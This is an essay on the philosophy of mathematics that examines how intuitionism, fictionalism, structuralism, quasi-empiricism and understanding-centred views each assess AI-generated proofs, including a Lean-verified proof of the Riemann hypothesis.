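- A proof of "there exists an x with property P" is a particular x, together with a proof that it has P.
- A proof of "every x has property P" is a method that takes any x and produces a proof that it has P.

Proofs that meet these conditions are called constructive, and ordinary mathematics, which uses excluded middle freely, is called classical. The list leaves "method" undefined, so it is not a formal definition.

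A well-known theorem shows the difference. An irrational number, such as √2, is one that is not a ratio of whole numbers. The theorem says that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. The classical proof is short:

1. The number √2^√2 is either rational or irrational.
2. If it is rational, let a and b both be √2.
3. If it is irrational, let a be √2^√2 and let b be √2. Then a^b is √2 to the power √2 × √2, which is √2 squared, or 2.

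The proof shows that one of two pairs works, but not which one. An intuitionist objects to line 1, which asserts that one of two cases holds without establishing which, and so denies that anyone has yet proved that such numbers exist. Such a line is easy to overlook. The logician Michael Rathjen describes arguing by cases as an almost automatic habit for people trained in classical mathematics.

Intuitionists can still prove the theorem by giving a specific pair of irrational numbers. Let a be √2 and let b be log₂ 9, the power of 2 that gives 9. Then a^b is 3. If b were a ratio p/q of positive whole numbers, 2^p would equal 9^q, which is impossible because 2^p is even and 9^q is odd. So b is irrational.

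Other parts of classical mathematics do not hold in intuitionism. Brouwer allowed a real number to be an endless sequence of approximations that someone is still choosing. Consider the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. If the approximations so far fit both a number slightly below 0 and one slightly above it, nobody can yet say what the function's value is, so for Brouwer it isn't defined for every real number. He concluded that any function defined for every real number must be continuous, with no jumps, which contradicts classical mathematics. By his later standards, even the fixed-point theorem that had made him famous as a young man holds only in an approximate form.

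### Dummett's argument from meaning

In the 1970s the philosopher Michael Dummett argued for intuitionistic logic from a claim about language rather than from Brouwer's account of time. He held that people learn what a sentence means from how others use it, so its meaning can't include anything that never shows up in use. Mathematicians use a theorem by proving it or by recognizing a proof of it. Dummett concluded that understanding a mathematical sentence means knowing what would count as a proof of it.

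Platonists say we understand a mathematical sentence by knowing what would make it true, even if nobody could ever find out whether it is. Dummett asked how anyone could display or teach that knowledge. If meaning instead depends on proof, we have no general reason to accept "A or not A", because there may be no proof of either. This argument doesn't rely on private mental constructions, which Dummett thought led towards solipsism.

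But mathematicians also use excluded middle, constantly and with very little disagreement. If use determines meaning, it is hard to see why this use shouldn't count. Dummett can reply that some habits of inference don't fit the meanings the rest of the practice gives to the words. That may be so, but then use alone doesn't settle the question, and a classical mathematician can ask why excluded middle is the habit to give up.

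Dummett also had trouble explaining truth. He asked whether 598,017 + 246,532 = 844,549 was true before anyone did the sum. If "true" means that someone has a proof, it wasn't, which seems odd when any schoolchild could have worked it out. If "true" means that a proof exists, even if nobody has found it, then Dummett is close to being a Platonist about proofs. He never chose consistently between the two meanings. It helps that he counted an indirect proof as a proof if a known method would convert it into a direct one, of the sort Heyting's conditions describe. By that standard, being able to add seems close enough to having the proof, but before 2026 there was no comparable method for the Riemann hypothesis.

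### Proofs that run

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf turned Heyting's conditions into a formal system. In his type theory, each statement is a type, roughly a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is a program that produces data of that kind. For example, a proof of "A and B" produces a pair. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro 2026) points out that in this system, a proof that every x has a suitable y is already a function that takes each x to a suitable y.

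Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime can be written this way. The program takes a number n, multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and returns the smallest divisor of the sum that is greater than 1. Given 4, it computes 24 + 1 = 25 and returns 5. It also returns a proof that the answer is a prime larger than n. Dividing the sum by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so the divisor is larger than n, and the smallest divisor above 1 is always prime.

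Brouwer would have thought that such a program leaves out the mathematics. A computer handles symbols, which for him come after the mental activity. He even wrote that experiences attributed to other people "are true only as anticipations and hypotheses". On this view, if you hear that Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis, you have at best a hypothesis about what you would experience if you went through the proof.

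In later work, Brouwer described mathematics as the activity of a "creating subject", an idealized mind with perfect memory and unlimited time. Such a mind could manage 17 million lines. But a truth has to be part of its past or present experience, and it is hard to say what an idealized mind has experienced except by asking what real people have done. If one suggests that Claude has the necessary experience, Brouwer's standard would require Claude to be aware of one moment giving way to the next. Its written proofs can't show this awareness, because he thought language was separate from the mental activity of doing mathematics.

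Heyting agreed that no finite set of rules could capture mathematical thought, but he also held that mathematical statements come with different grades of evidence. He considered 2 + 2 = 4 more evident than 1002 + 2 = 1004, because we establish the larger sum by a general rule instead of counting. So a follower of Brouwer can accept that some parts of mathematics are less clear than others.

For those who follow Martin-Löf, the best sort of proof is a program that a computer has checked, because it makes every construction explicit. It doesn't matter who wrote the program, but it has to run. Lean's language is also a type theory, but Lean adds an axiom of choice, which provides an object of a given type whenever one exists, without any way of computing it. Together with Lean's other axioms, it implies excluded middle. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann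 Hypothesis*, confirmed that the Riemann proof depends on the axiom of choice. The proof is therefore classical, and even intuitionists who welcome computer-checked proofs can't accept it as it stands.

### Recovering constructive proofs

Intuitionists can often repair a classical proof without understanding it. In the early 1930s Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found ways to translate classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic. *Friedman's A-Translation* (Selinger, 1992) presents a version that puts "not not" in front of every "or", every "there exists" and every equation. To an intuitionist, "not not A" means only that nobody can refute A, which is generally weaker than A.

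Excluded middle becomes "not not (A or not A)", which intuitionists can prove. Suppose "A or not A" led to a contradiction. Then A would too, since A implies "A or not A". This proves "not A", which also implies "A or not A", so we have a contradiction. Therefore, nobody can refute "A or not A".

In this way, every proof in Peano arithmetic becomes a proof in Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms about numbers but uses intuitionistic logic. The translated conclusion is usually weaker than the original, but not when the original says that every number passes a computable test. In that case, the translated proof shows that no number can fail. For any particular number, a calculation will show whether it passes or fails, and since it can't fail, it passes. Heyting arithmetic therefore proves every statement of this form that Peano arithmetic proves. Logicians call this a conservation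 result, because adding excluded middle to Heyting arithmetic produces no new theorems of that form.

The same holds for statements that for every x there is a y such that x and y together pass a computable test. Friedman (1998), in *classical over intuitionistic*, credits this result for arithmetic to Gödel, but says his own technique makes the proof "about .01% as difficult". Let A be the statement that such a y exists for a given x.

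1. The double-negation translation gives a constructive proof that if A leads to a contradiction, then there is a contradiction.
2. Replace "contradiction" with A throughout this proof, and replace each equation E with "E or A". Every step remains valid, because all that the proof assumes about a contradiction is that anything follows from it, and A now implies each of the altered equations.
3. After some simplification, the conclusion becomes "if A leads to A, then A".
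4. A obviously leads to A, so A holds.

The test must be computable. In an exchange with Friedman, the logician Joseph Shoenfield suggested a counterexample like the claim that every program either stops or runs forever. Classical arithmetic proves this at once, but intuitionistic arithmetic doesn't. In *Classical over Intuitionistic*, Friedman (1998) replied that the claim doesn't have the required form. No computable test can confirm in every case that a program will run forever.

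Friedman extended the method from arithmetic to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, the standard axioms for sets without the axiom of choice. The intuitionistic version has to include the right axioms, and Friedman's *The consistency of classical set theory relative to a set theory* uses Collection, which is equivalent to the more usual Replacement in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic. The result can also be useful in practice, since Miquel's *A Strongly Normalising Curry-Howard Correspondence for IZF Set Theory* shows how to extract a working program from an intuitionistic set-theoretic proof that a function on the whole numbers exists. Adding the axiom of choice to ZF gives ZFC, but this makes no difference here, because Gödel's later work implies that choice adds no new theorems about whole numbers.

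Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean can establish exactly those statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers that follow from ZFC together with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Friedman's result for ZF therefore doesn't cover every Lean proof. This is true even without the axiom of choice, because Carneiro shows that with excluded middle alone, Lean's type theory can prove that ZF is consistent, which ZF can't do if it is consistent.

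An intuitionist can also reach the conclusion through Hilbert's argument that a consistent system is right whenever it proves that every number passes a test, because that argument is constructive. Given the proof that Lagarias's inequality follows from the Riemann hypothesis, an intuitionist can accept the inequality for every number by also assuming that Lean's logic is consistent. This amounts to assuming that ZFC with those enormous cardinals is consistent, which is a lot to ask of someone who doubts that the cardinals exist, but much less than asking them to believe in the cardinals. The Riemann proof may not need the cardinals at all. To find out, someone would have to trace what the proof uses or rewrite it in a weaker system.

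### Which of the four are true yet?

The Jacobian counterexample meets Heyting's conditions for a proof of existence because it gives a particular map together with a calculation. Brouwer could have done the algebra in his head, or at least with paper to help his memory. Platonists would say that Keller's conjecture was false from the start. Brouwer would have disagreed only about the timing, since for him it became false when someone carried out the calculation.

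An intuitionist would want to know whether the number theory in the unit distance disproof relies on excluded middle. Friedman's result makes this less worrying. The points can have coordinates with exact finite descriptions, so a computer could count the pairs at distance 1. For a fixed δ, the theorem is that for every number N, some arrangement of more than N points passes a computable test. If the classical proof can be carried out in ZF, there is also a constructive one, which provides a program for finding the arrangements. Brouwer would still say that Gowers has only a hypothesis about the number theory he took on trust.

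By Brouwer's standard the Riemann hypothesis is not false but not yet true, and somebody may be able to make it true using one of the shorter versions of the proof. Dummett's standard is easier to meet because he accepted indirect proofs that a known method can convert into direct ones. The translations are such a method for the whole-number form of the hypothesis, if the proof can be carried out in ZFC. Followers of Martin-Löf can accept that form now if they trust that Lean is consistent, but they would learn little from the constructive proof that they couldn't learn from the test itself, since the proof would show only that each number passes.

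For Brouwer, the claims in the unread manuscripts are neither true nor false unless somebody has settled them in another way. To settle a claim by reading its proof, a reader would have to check the method of proof as well as the signs. An intuitionist will reject an existence proof that uses the method used for √2^√2, even if every sign in it is right.

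## Fictionalism, structuralism and the comparison with empirical science

Intuitionists reject some proofs that other mathematicians accept. Fictionalists accept the usual proofs but deny that the theorems are true. They think "3 is prime" is untrue because the number 3 doesn't exist, just as "the tooth fairy is generous" is untrue because there is no tooth fairy. Structuralists think that 3 is only a position in a pattern. Quasi-empiricists care less about what numbers are than about how people test claims about them, which they think resembles how scientists test theories.

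### True in the story of mathematics

Hartry Field, who challenged Platonists to explain why mathematicians are so reliable, introduced fictionalism in 1980. *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) presents the main argument for it as a reversal of Frege's argument for Platonism. Both sides agree that "4 is even" can be true only if the number 4 exists and is abstract. Platonists hold that the sentence is true and conclude that the number exists, while fictionalists deny that there are abstract objects and conclude that the sentence is not true. According to the entry, fictionalists have no compelling argument that abstract objects don't exist, and their best hope is to show that we can do without them.

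They first have to explain what is right about "3 is prime" and wrong about "3 is composite". Field answers that the first is true *in the story of mathematics*, just as it is true in the story of Santa Claus that he wears a red suit. Field's story of mathematics is roughly whatever follows from the axioms that mathematicians accept. This view is close to the formalism of Landsman and Singh, except that they think a theorem is neither true nor false, whereas Field thinks it makes a claim that is false.

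Claims about *every* number are an exception. If there are no numbers, then it is true that every whole number satisfies Lagarias's inequality, and also true that every whole number violates it, because neither claim can have a counterexample. Fictionalists therefore can't use literal truth to tell good mathematics from bad, and have to rely entirely on what is true in the story.

Mark Balaguer, who defends both fictionalism and his own version of Platonism, thinks Field is wrong about what makes a mathematical sentence correct. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute it, so for Field it is neither correct nor incorrect. If someone found a new axiom that everybody considered obvious and that implied the hypothesis, mathematicians would say they had discovered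 that the hypothesis was right all along, but Field would have to say that it became right when they adopted the axiom. Balaguer instead calls a sentence correct if it *would* have been true had the Platonist's objects existed. This fits the way mathematicians talk, but it makes fictionalists agree with Platonists about everything except whether the objects exist.

### Physics without numbers

The main objection to fictionalism is Quine and Putnam's argument that physics can't do without numbers. Field replied by restating Newton's theory of gravitation without them. Physicists usually assign each point in space and time a set of coordinates and a number for the gravitational potential there. Field instead used relations among the points themselves, such as one point lying between two others, or the potential differing more between one pair of points than between another. He then argued that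 adding mathematics to such a theory only shortens the reasoning, since any conclusion about the physical world that follows with numbers also follows without them. If so, a theory of numbers can be safe to use even if it is false.

Stewart Shapiro objected that if "follows" means "has a derivation", some statements follow from Field's theory only with the help of mathematics. The theory has enough points to encode arithmetic, so by Gödel's second theorem it can't derive a coded statement of its own consistency, but one can derive that statement by adding mathematics. David Malament argued that Field's method would fail for quantum mechanics. Balaguer disagrees, and the question is still open.

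Many fictionalists now take an easier route. They argue that numbers would have no effects even if they existed, so the physical world would be the same without them. "The number of Martian moons is 2" conveys something correct about Mars whether or not there is a number 2. Mark Colyvan and Alan Baker answer that mathematics sometimes explains physical facts as well as describing them. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and biologists think this is because 13 and 17 are prime. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle would meet a species with a 4-year cycle every time they emerged, but cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet it only every 52 years. A fictionalist can reply that the explanation is really about years, since 13 years can't be divided into equal blocks of several whole years. That reply works for cicadas, but it is harder to see how it would work for quantum mechanics, where there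 is no agreed way to state the physical facts without the mathematics.

On this view, a machine that derives a theorem shows what the story already implies. Neither machines nor people need contact with abstract objects to do this, so fictionalists have less trouble than Platonists explaining how either could be reliable. But fictionalists have to tell mathematicians that most of their theorems are untrue, which John Burgess considers "comically immodest" given the track records of philosophy and mathematics. Field replies that the aim was to explain why ordinary mathematics is perfectly fine as it is.

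### Positions in a pattern

Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Their parents then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both start from the empty set, ∅, which has no members, and both call the set containing only ∅ the number 1. After that their lessons differ:

- Ernie: 1 = {∅}, 2 = {∅, 1}, 3 = {∅, 1, 2}
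- Johnny: 1 = {∅}, 2 = {1}, 3 = {2}

Benacerraf imagined two people, Ernie and Johnny, who identify numbers with different sets. Ernie says that 1 is a member of 3, while Johnny says that the only member of 3 is 2. Yet both can prove the usual theorems of arithmetic and count things correctly. If 3 were really a set, it would have to be one particular set, but nothing we know about 3 favours Ernie's set over Johnny's. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, or objects of any kind, and that what matters about 3 is its position after 2 and before 4.

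Shapiro developed this into a kind of Platonism. He thinks the whole pattern of positions exists even if nothing fills it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Structuralism* compares these positions to political offices. "The vice president presides over the Senate" is about the office, whoever holds it. Similarly, "3" names a position that Ernie's set, Johnny's set or anything else could fill.

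Geoffrey Hellman avoids this commitment. For him, 2 + 3 = 5 means that, necessarily, in any system that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic, the things in the roles of 2 and 3 add up to the thing in the role of 5. If no such system were possible, this claim would be trivially true, and so would 2 + 3 = 6. He therefore adds that such a system is possible.

Shapiro's version has trouble with the imaginary number i and its negative, −i, which both give −1 when squared. If you swap them throughout the algebra of complex numbers, every true equation stays true, so they stand in the same pattern of relations. If a position is nothing more than its relations to other positions, they should be one number, but they are two. Some structuralists reply that their distinctness is a basic fact about the structure. Hellman doesn't face this problem, but he has to explain how anyone knows that an infinite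 system is possible, just as Shapiro has to explain how anyone knows that the structure exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, both rely on the coherence of the axioms, and neither defines coherence in simpler terms.

### Could a system trained on text grasp a structure?

A language model that has only read about lemons may be missing something important, their taste. If structuralists are right, there is nothing comparable to miss about numbers, because all there is to know about them is how they relate to one another, and text can state those relations.

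Some evidence suggests that models learn them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, examined how eight models from three families encode the numbers from 0 to 999. The models represented a number by its place in many repeating cycles, much as a clock's hands show the time. The same 63 cycles stood out in all eight models, which showed no such agreement in how they encoded other pieces of text. The researchers could usually recover the number a model was processing from its internal activity with over 90 per cent accuracy. These results show that the models encode numbers in an orderly way, but do not show that they grasp a sequence with no end. The agreement between the models may also partly reflect their similar design.

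*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports that small models trained on arithmetic without zero had difficulty extending it to zero, although earlier training on ordinary language helped. The models used GPT-2's 2019 design, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Without Morphisms*, tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on moving between structures. They asked seven models to restate theorems in the language of a neighbouring field. For example, every vector space has a basis, a set of building blocks that combine to give each element in exactly one way. Modules are like vector spaces, except that the numbers multiplying their elements need not allow division, and some modules have no basis. A faithful translation into the language of modules must therefore add the condition that division is possible.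 When translating into more general language, the models made the statement too broad in 60.6 per cent of cases and too narrow in none. When translating the other way, they made it too narrow in 28.3 per cent and too broad in 0.3 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned which words correspond without learning to carry the assumptions across, and that a stronger model would not close the gap. Their results give some reason to doubt the second claim, since the most capable model was the one that least often made the error of covering too much. When they told models to state every assumption, the models usually included the missing one, but also included it where it was unnecessary. For a structuralist, this is a real gap in understanding, but students have similar gaps, and nothing about it suggests that learning from text causes it.

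### Testing mathematics by its consequences

Frege's axioms looked obvious until Russell derived a contradiction from them. Lakatos, in work written after his classroom dialogue about polyhedra, took such episodes as a model for mathematics in general. On the traditional view, the truth of the axioms guarantees the truth of the theorems. Lakatos thought that a false consequence can also show that the assumptions are wrong, as in physics, so mathematicians who find an unacceptable consequence go back and revise their assumptions.

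Quine compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. Mathematics lies near the middle, where any change would disturb almost everything else. We are therefore very reluctant to revise it, but Quine thought that even principles of logic are open to revision (Hadari and Koberda, 2026, *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*).

The obvious objection to comparing mathematics with empirical science is that nobody treats observations as tests of arithmetic. When two drops of water merge into one, we don't start to doubt that 1 + 1 = 2. Einstein's physics showed that physical space doesn't satisfy Euclid's axioms, but it didn't refute Euclid's theorems. Quine could say that we protect arithmetic because giving it up would force us to revise so many other beliefs, but this doesn't explain why we can't imagine what would count as evidence against it. The comparison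 is more plausible for set theory, since mathematicians accept some of its axioms partly because of what follows from them.

Putnam called a method quasi-empirical if it works like a scientist's but takes its data from proofs and calculations instead of physical observations. The best example is the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis before 2026. By 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked more than twelve trillion zeros of the zeta function, in order of height, and every one had real part ½.

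Mathematicians had good reason not to treat this as conclusive. Gauss's estimate for the number of primes below x, the logarithmic integral, is too high for every x from 2 upwards that anyone has checked directly. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is too low for infinitely many x. The smallest known x where this happens is near 10³¹⁶, far too large for direct counting.

The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed. For the Riemann hypothesis, Platt and Trudgian examined every zero up to a certain height, and mathematicians had also proved close relatives of the hypothesis. Nobody could search the polynomial maps in Keller's conjecture as thoroughly, so 87 years without a counterexample was much weaker evidence. AI systems settled three famous conjectures among the four cases, and two of them were false.

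AI systems now supply another kind of evidence, because they can often guess an answer that they can't prove. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, think mathematicians will need standard procedures for citing such guesses responsibly. One procedure would be to record the guesses in advance and count how many turn out to be right, as people do with weather forecasts. But the questions that mathematicians settle are probably easier than those that stay open, so a good record on settled questions may not carry over to open ones. Also, a model trained on the literature in 2025 might have called the Riemann hypothesis true only because most mathematicians thought so, in which case its answer would not be additional evidence.

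### Telescopes and proof checkers

Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians came to accept proofs that relied on large computations, such as that of the four colour theorem. Thomas Tymoczko had argued that this proof made mathematics partly experimental. Authors began to publish code that others could run, to separate the computed parts of a proof from the rest, and to compare the output with known results. These practices brought standards of proof closer to those of natural science, where both theory and well-run experiments count as sources of truth.

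Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, uses astronomy to describe how AI is changing mathematics. Mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, finding proofs and interpreting them, and AI is separating the two jobs. Cutts estimates that just reading the Riemann proof would take a person more than 13 working years, so a mathematician who wants to study it has to depend on instruments.

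The comparison with empirical science fits the division of labour better than it fits the evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mathematicians establish conclusions relative to axioms, while scientists reach provisional beliefs about the physical world by observing it. A telescope's image depends on light from the star, but Lean's kernel receives no signal from the zeros of the zeta function when it checks a proof about them. Its result depends only on the code and the rules. A quasi-empiricist can rightly reply that our confidence that the kernel ran properly is still empirical, but that confidence is about a computer and doesn't make the theorem an empirical claim.

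Hadari and Koberda propose more literal experiments. They want to build communities of AI systems with different abilities and aims, let the systems develop mathematics, and compare the resulting concepts. The experiments would yield real observations, but of how mathematics develops rather than of numbers.

### The four cases again

Taken literally, fictionalism makes Keller's Jacobian conjecture trivially true, because if there are no polynomial maps, Alpöge's counterexample doesn't exist. But the conjecture is false in the story of mathematics, so a fictionalist will stop trying to prove it, just as a Platonist will. Structuralists will say that any system with the structure of the complex numbers has three points that the map sends to the same point. Quasi-empiricists have the least to explain, since a single calculation overturned a general claim, much as Lakatos described.

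The unit distance disproof fits structuralism because it used relations in a different structure to solve a problem about points in the plane. On Field's view, the checks by nine mathematicians are good evidence that the result follows from accepted axioms. A quasi-empiricist would also value the two Lean versions but note that they are not fully independent, since both assume the same two older theorems.

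All three views can accept the Riemann proof, though Field's fictionalism requires that its axioms be ones mathematicians accept. If the proof turned out to need inaccessible cardinals, Field would have to decide whether they are part of the story. Formalists think nobody had established anything about the hypothesis in general before November 2026, whereas quasi-empiricists think there was already strong evidence for it and the proof added much stronger evidence.

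Quasi-empiricists would treat the unread manuscripts like readings from an uncalibrated instrument. If specialists picked 50 of them at random and found every proof correct, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of the whole collection had faulty proofs. A quasi-empiricist would consider that a good reason to believe any one of the remaining results, and so would a Platonist who cares about reliable methods. A formalist would still refuse to call it a theorem, and Field would say that it is probably true in the story. But on any of these views, a mathematician whose own theorem depended on one of the unread papers would have reason to read it first.

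## The view that proofs exist to give people understanding

A mathematician who relies on one of the unread manuscripts should read it to find out whether it is right. Some mathematicians and philosophers think understanding is a more important reason to read proofs. They hold that mathematics exists to help people understand things such as numbers, shapes and functions, and that a correct proof nobody understands does little to serve that purpose. Their view is about the purpose of mathematics, so it is compatible with almost any view about what numbers are.

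### Thurston's primes and Rav's oracle

The American topologist William Thurston gave the best-known statement of the view in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He noticed that people new to computers will print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want it. In a passage that Weatherall and Wolfson quote, he concludes that "what they want is understanding". He explained the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem in the same way, saying that mathematicians had little doubt that the theorem was true but still wanted to understand why.

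Thurston repeated the point in 2010, when a student asked online what someone who was no Gauss could contribute to mathematics. Bessis quotes his answer in *The fall of the theorem economy*: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston thought that even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered less for what it states than for the mathematics people developed while trying to prove it.

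In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. Rav thought this would be paradise for a formalist like Hilbert but would destroy mathematics. Mathematicians invent most of their concepts and methods while they look for proofs, and with an oracle they would not need to look.

They might not stop. The oracle could give them proofs, since they could ask whether a theorem has a formal proof of under a thousand symbols, then under two thousand, and so on. Once they knew the length of the shortest proof, they could ask for its symbols one at a time. Rav would say that such a proof explains no more than a bare "yes", and that seems right. But mathematicians could also ask which assumptions the theorem needs, or whether it still holds in four dimensions, and the answers would be good clues to why it is true. So the oracle would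 end mathematics only if mathematicians just wanted to know which statements are true, and Rav himself thinks they want much more.

Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes a more realistic danger. One of the theorems Bessis is proudest of was easy to prove, and the hard part was finding the definitions that made it easy to state. Universities nevertheless gave the best jobs to people who proved hard theorems. This worked well enough as long as solving a famous problem was good evidence that the solver had a new idea. Bessis thinks AI has begun to make that evidence less reliable.

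The Riemann proof may be an example. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. This is weak evidence, since Zador is not a mathematician and the proof might still contain a new connection. But if the report holds up, the most famous problem in number theory has been solved without the new theory that many people hoped the answer would bring.

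### Useless proofs and useful mistakes

Weatherall and Wolfson turn Thurston's and Rav's remarks into a more careful argument. They say a proof has "epistemic value" if it is well suited to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. This includes giving people reasons to believe theorems, as well as helping them understand and develop the subject. They call a proof correct if someone could formalize it, and argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

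Correctness isn't enough to make a proof valuable, because a correct proof can establish something that nobody cares about. Weatherall and Wolfson ask whether a theorem helps mathematicians with what they are trying to do. They add that a valuable proof shows why its theorem is true, by deriving it from things the reader already understands.

They do accept that just knowing a theorem is true can be useful if other results depend on it. This concession is significant for the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists have proved many results on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and Alpöge's proof established them all at once. People can use those results without understanding his proof, and they already understand how the results follow from the hypothesis.

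It is harder to argue that correctness isn't necessary. Weatherall and Wolfson point out that mathematicians hardly ever settle a dispute about a proof by formalizing it. They don't claim that some good proofs can't be formalized, because if mathematicians accepted such a proof, logicians would probably design a formal system to fit it. Formalization has played little part in settling disputes for most of the history of mathematics, but that is changing. Scholze turned to Lean to be sure of his own argument, and mathematicians who accept the Riemann proof do so almost entirely because of Lean.

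Their other evidence comes from mistakes, which can be more productive than most correct proofs. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published the first part of *Analysis Situs*, which founded the field now called algebraic topology and was full of errors. He claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology (roughly, a way of counting holes) as a sphere must be a sphere. He later found a space that passes this test without being a sphere, so he asked whether a stricter test would work. That question became the Poincaré conjecture. By Weatherall and Wolfson's count, work on it and its relatives led to three Fields Medals, plus a fourth medal and a million-dollar prize, both of which the winner declined.

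One might object that Poincaré's argument was valuable as a mistake rather than as a proof. It gave nobody a good reason to believe his claim, which was false, and it led to the conjecture only because he discovered the error. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that an incorrect proof can't justify anything by itself. They reply that mathematicians' knowledge of theorems comes from a long process of looking for counterexamples, trying out methods and correcting errors, not from the finished proof. That may well be how people usually come to know theorems, but someone who thinks a proof has to be correct can accept all of this, since the process is supposed to end with a correct proof.

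### Is the Lean file a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger claim in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They start by distinguishing a proof from somebody's word. Mathematicians often take results from other fields on trust, but anyone with enough training can in principle check a proof for themselves. They can do this only if the proof is intelligible and people can share its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede note that many people regard formal proofs as the ideal, and suggest that the large number of formal proofs from AI is a reason to look for a different ideal. The introduction to their article defines a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight, and concludes that the AI "proofs" have none of these qualities.

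This conclusion is too sweeping. Anyone who knows some calculus can check the Jacobian counterexample without trusting anybody, and nine mathematicians understood the unit distance disproof well enough to write their own version. The description fits the original Riemann proof much better. Anyone can download the Lean code and check it without trusting Alpöge, but they have to trust software to go through steps they can't survey themselves.

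Even so, refusing to call the Lean file a proof may change only what the word means. For a formalist, a proof is a list of permitted steps, so the file contains one. De Toffoli and Duede want the word to mean an argument that people can grasp. Both sides can agree that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and that nobody could explain the whole argument when it appeared. De Toffoli herself argued in 2022, with John Burgess, that many disputes over whether good proofs have to be formalizable are merely about terminology.

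People still disagree about whether someone who relies on the Lean check has worse grounds for belief than someone who has followed an ordinary proof. De Toffoli and Duede think so, because the first person is relying on something like testimony. They may be right, but a definition of "proof" can't establish that.

Jeremy Avigad, who defends a version of the view that good informal proofs correspond to formal ones, takes a more conciliatory position. He agrees that mathematicians value understanding and that some computer-generated proofs provide little of it. He also thinks that the qualities that make a proof easy to understand help people judge whether it is correct. Understanding is therefore valuable to human readers in itself and also helps them find out what is true. But if a computer can check a proof by other means, people may no longer need to understand the proof to know that its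 conclusion is true, though understanding it would still be a benefit.

### From a result to a theory

Hadari and Koberda take a similar position. They distinguish four parts of mathematical work:

- Knowledge is the body of results available to mathematicians, along with the arguments and evidence for them.
- Understanding is a grasp of how the ideas in some piece of mathematics depend on one another.
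- Making sense is fitting new results into the rest of mathematics, and changing the rest where necessary. For example, mathematicians had to revise their idea of geometry after the discovery of spaces that don't obey Euclid's axioms.
- Figuring out is finding the concepts and questions that make a confusing subject intelligible. Robert Langlands did this in a seventeen-page handwritten letter to André Weil, which began a research programme that is still going on.

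Hadari and Koberda think that once Lean's maintainers had certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians had good public grounds for accepting the theorem. Explaining why the argument works, and which of its ideas might be useful elsewhere, "was a further mathematical undertaking". They also think OpenAI's manuscripts may add a great deal of knowledge if people check and correct them, and they point out that many contain sophisticated explanations. A good explanation in a mathematical paper used to be a sign that its author understood the subject, but the explanations in these manuscripts don't show that anybody at OpenAI did.

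These distinctions seem more helpful than asking whether something is "really" a proof. With them, we could say that people know the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. They leave open whether an AI system could itself understand, although Thurston was concerned with whether *people* understand.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes the stages between an unsolved problem and an established theory. He begins with the obvious aim of solving as many problems as possible, and then asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued it single-mindedly. They would get many wrong solutions, so someone has to verify them. They would also get correct solutions that nobody could read, and readable ones that nobody used. By repairing the aim each time, Tao arrives at five stages:

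1. Generation: somebody or something finds a proof.
2. Verification: people or computers check it.
3. Exposition: somebody writes it up clearly.
4. Digestion: other mathematicians absorb and accept the result, and use its ideas in their own work.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters the standard theory of its field. By this point it often has a more general statement and a better proof than the original.

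Until recently, someone who found a proof usually had to do much of this work along the way, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure progress. Tao warns that this may stop working because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. AI companies have strong incentives to announce solved problems and much weaker ones to help with textbooks. If proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians will have what he calls "proof indigestion".

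This was already happening when Tao wrote the essay. A website that collects Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-generated solutions, many of them probably correct, that no expert had offered to vouch for. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to judge the solutions. Tao also warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. His essay is dated 18 August 2026, three months before Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

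Tao expects AI to get better at exposition, but he thinks a proof can be too polished. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, and an annotated page from 1991 records his frustration, but he learned how Bourgain thought in the process. When human authors find a step difficult, they often leave signs, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, from which readers can tell that they should slow down. A machine may present the hard steps as smoothly as the easy ones.

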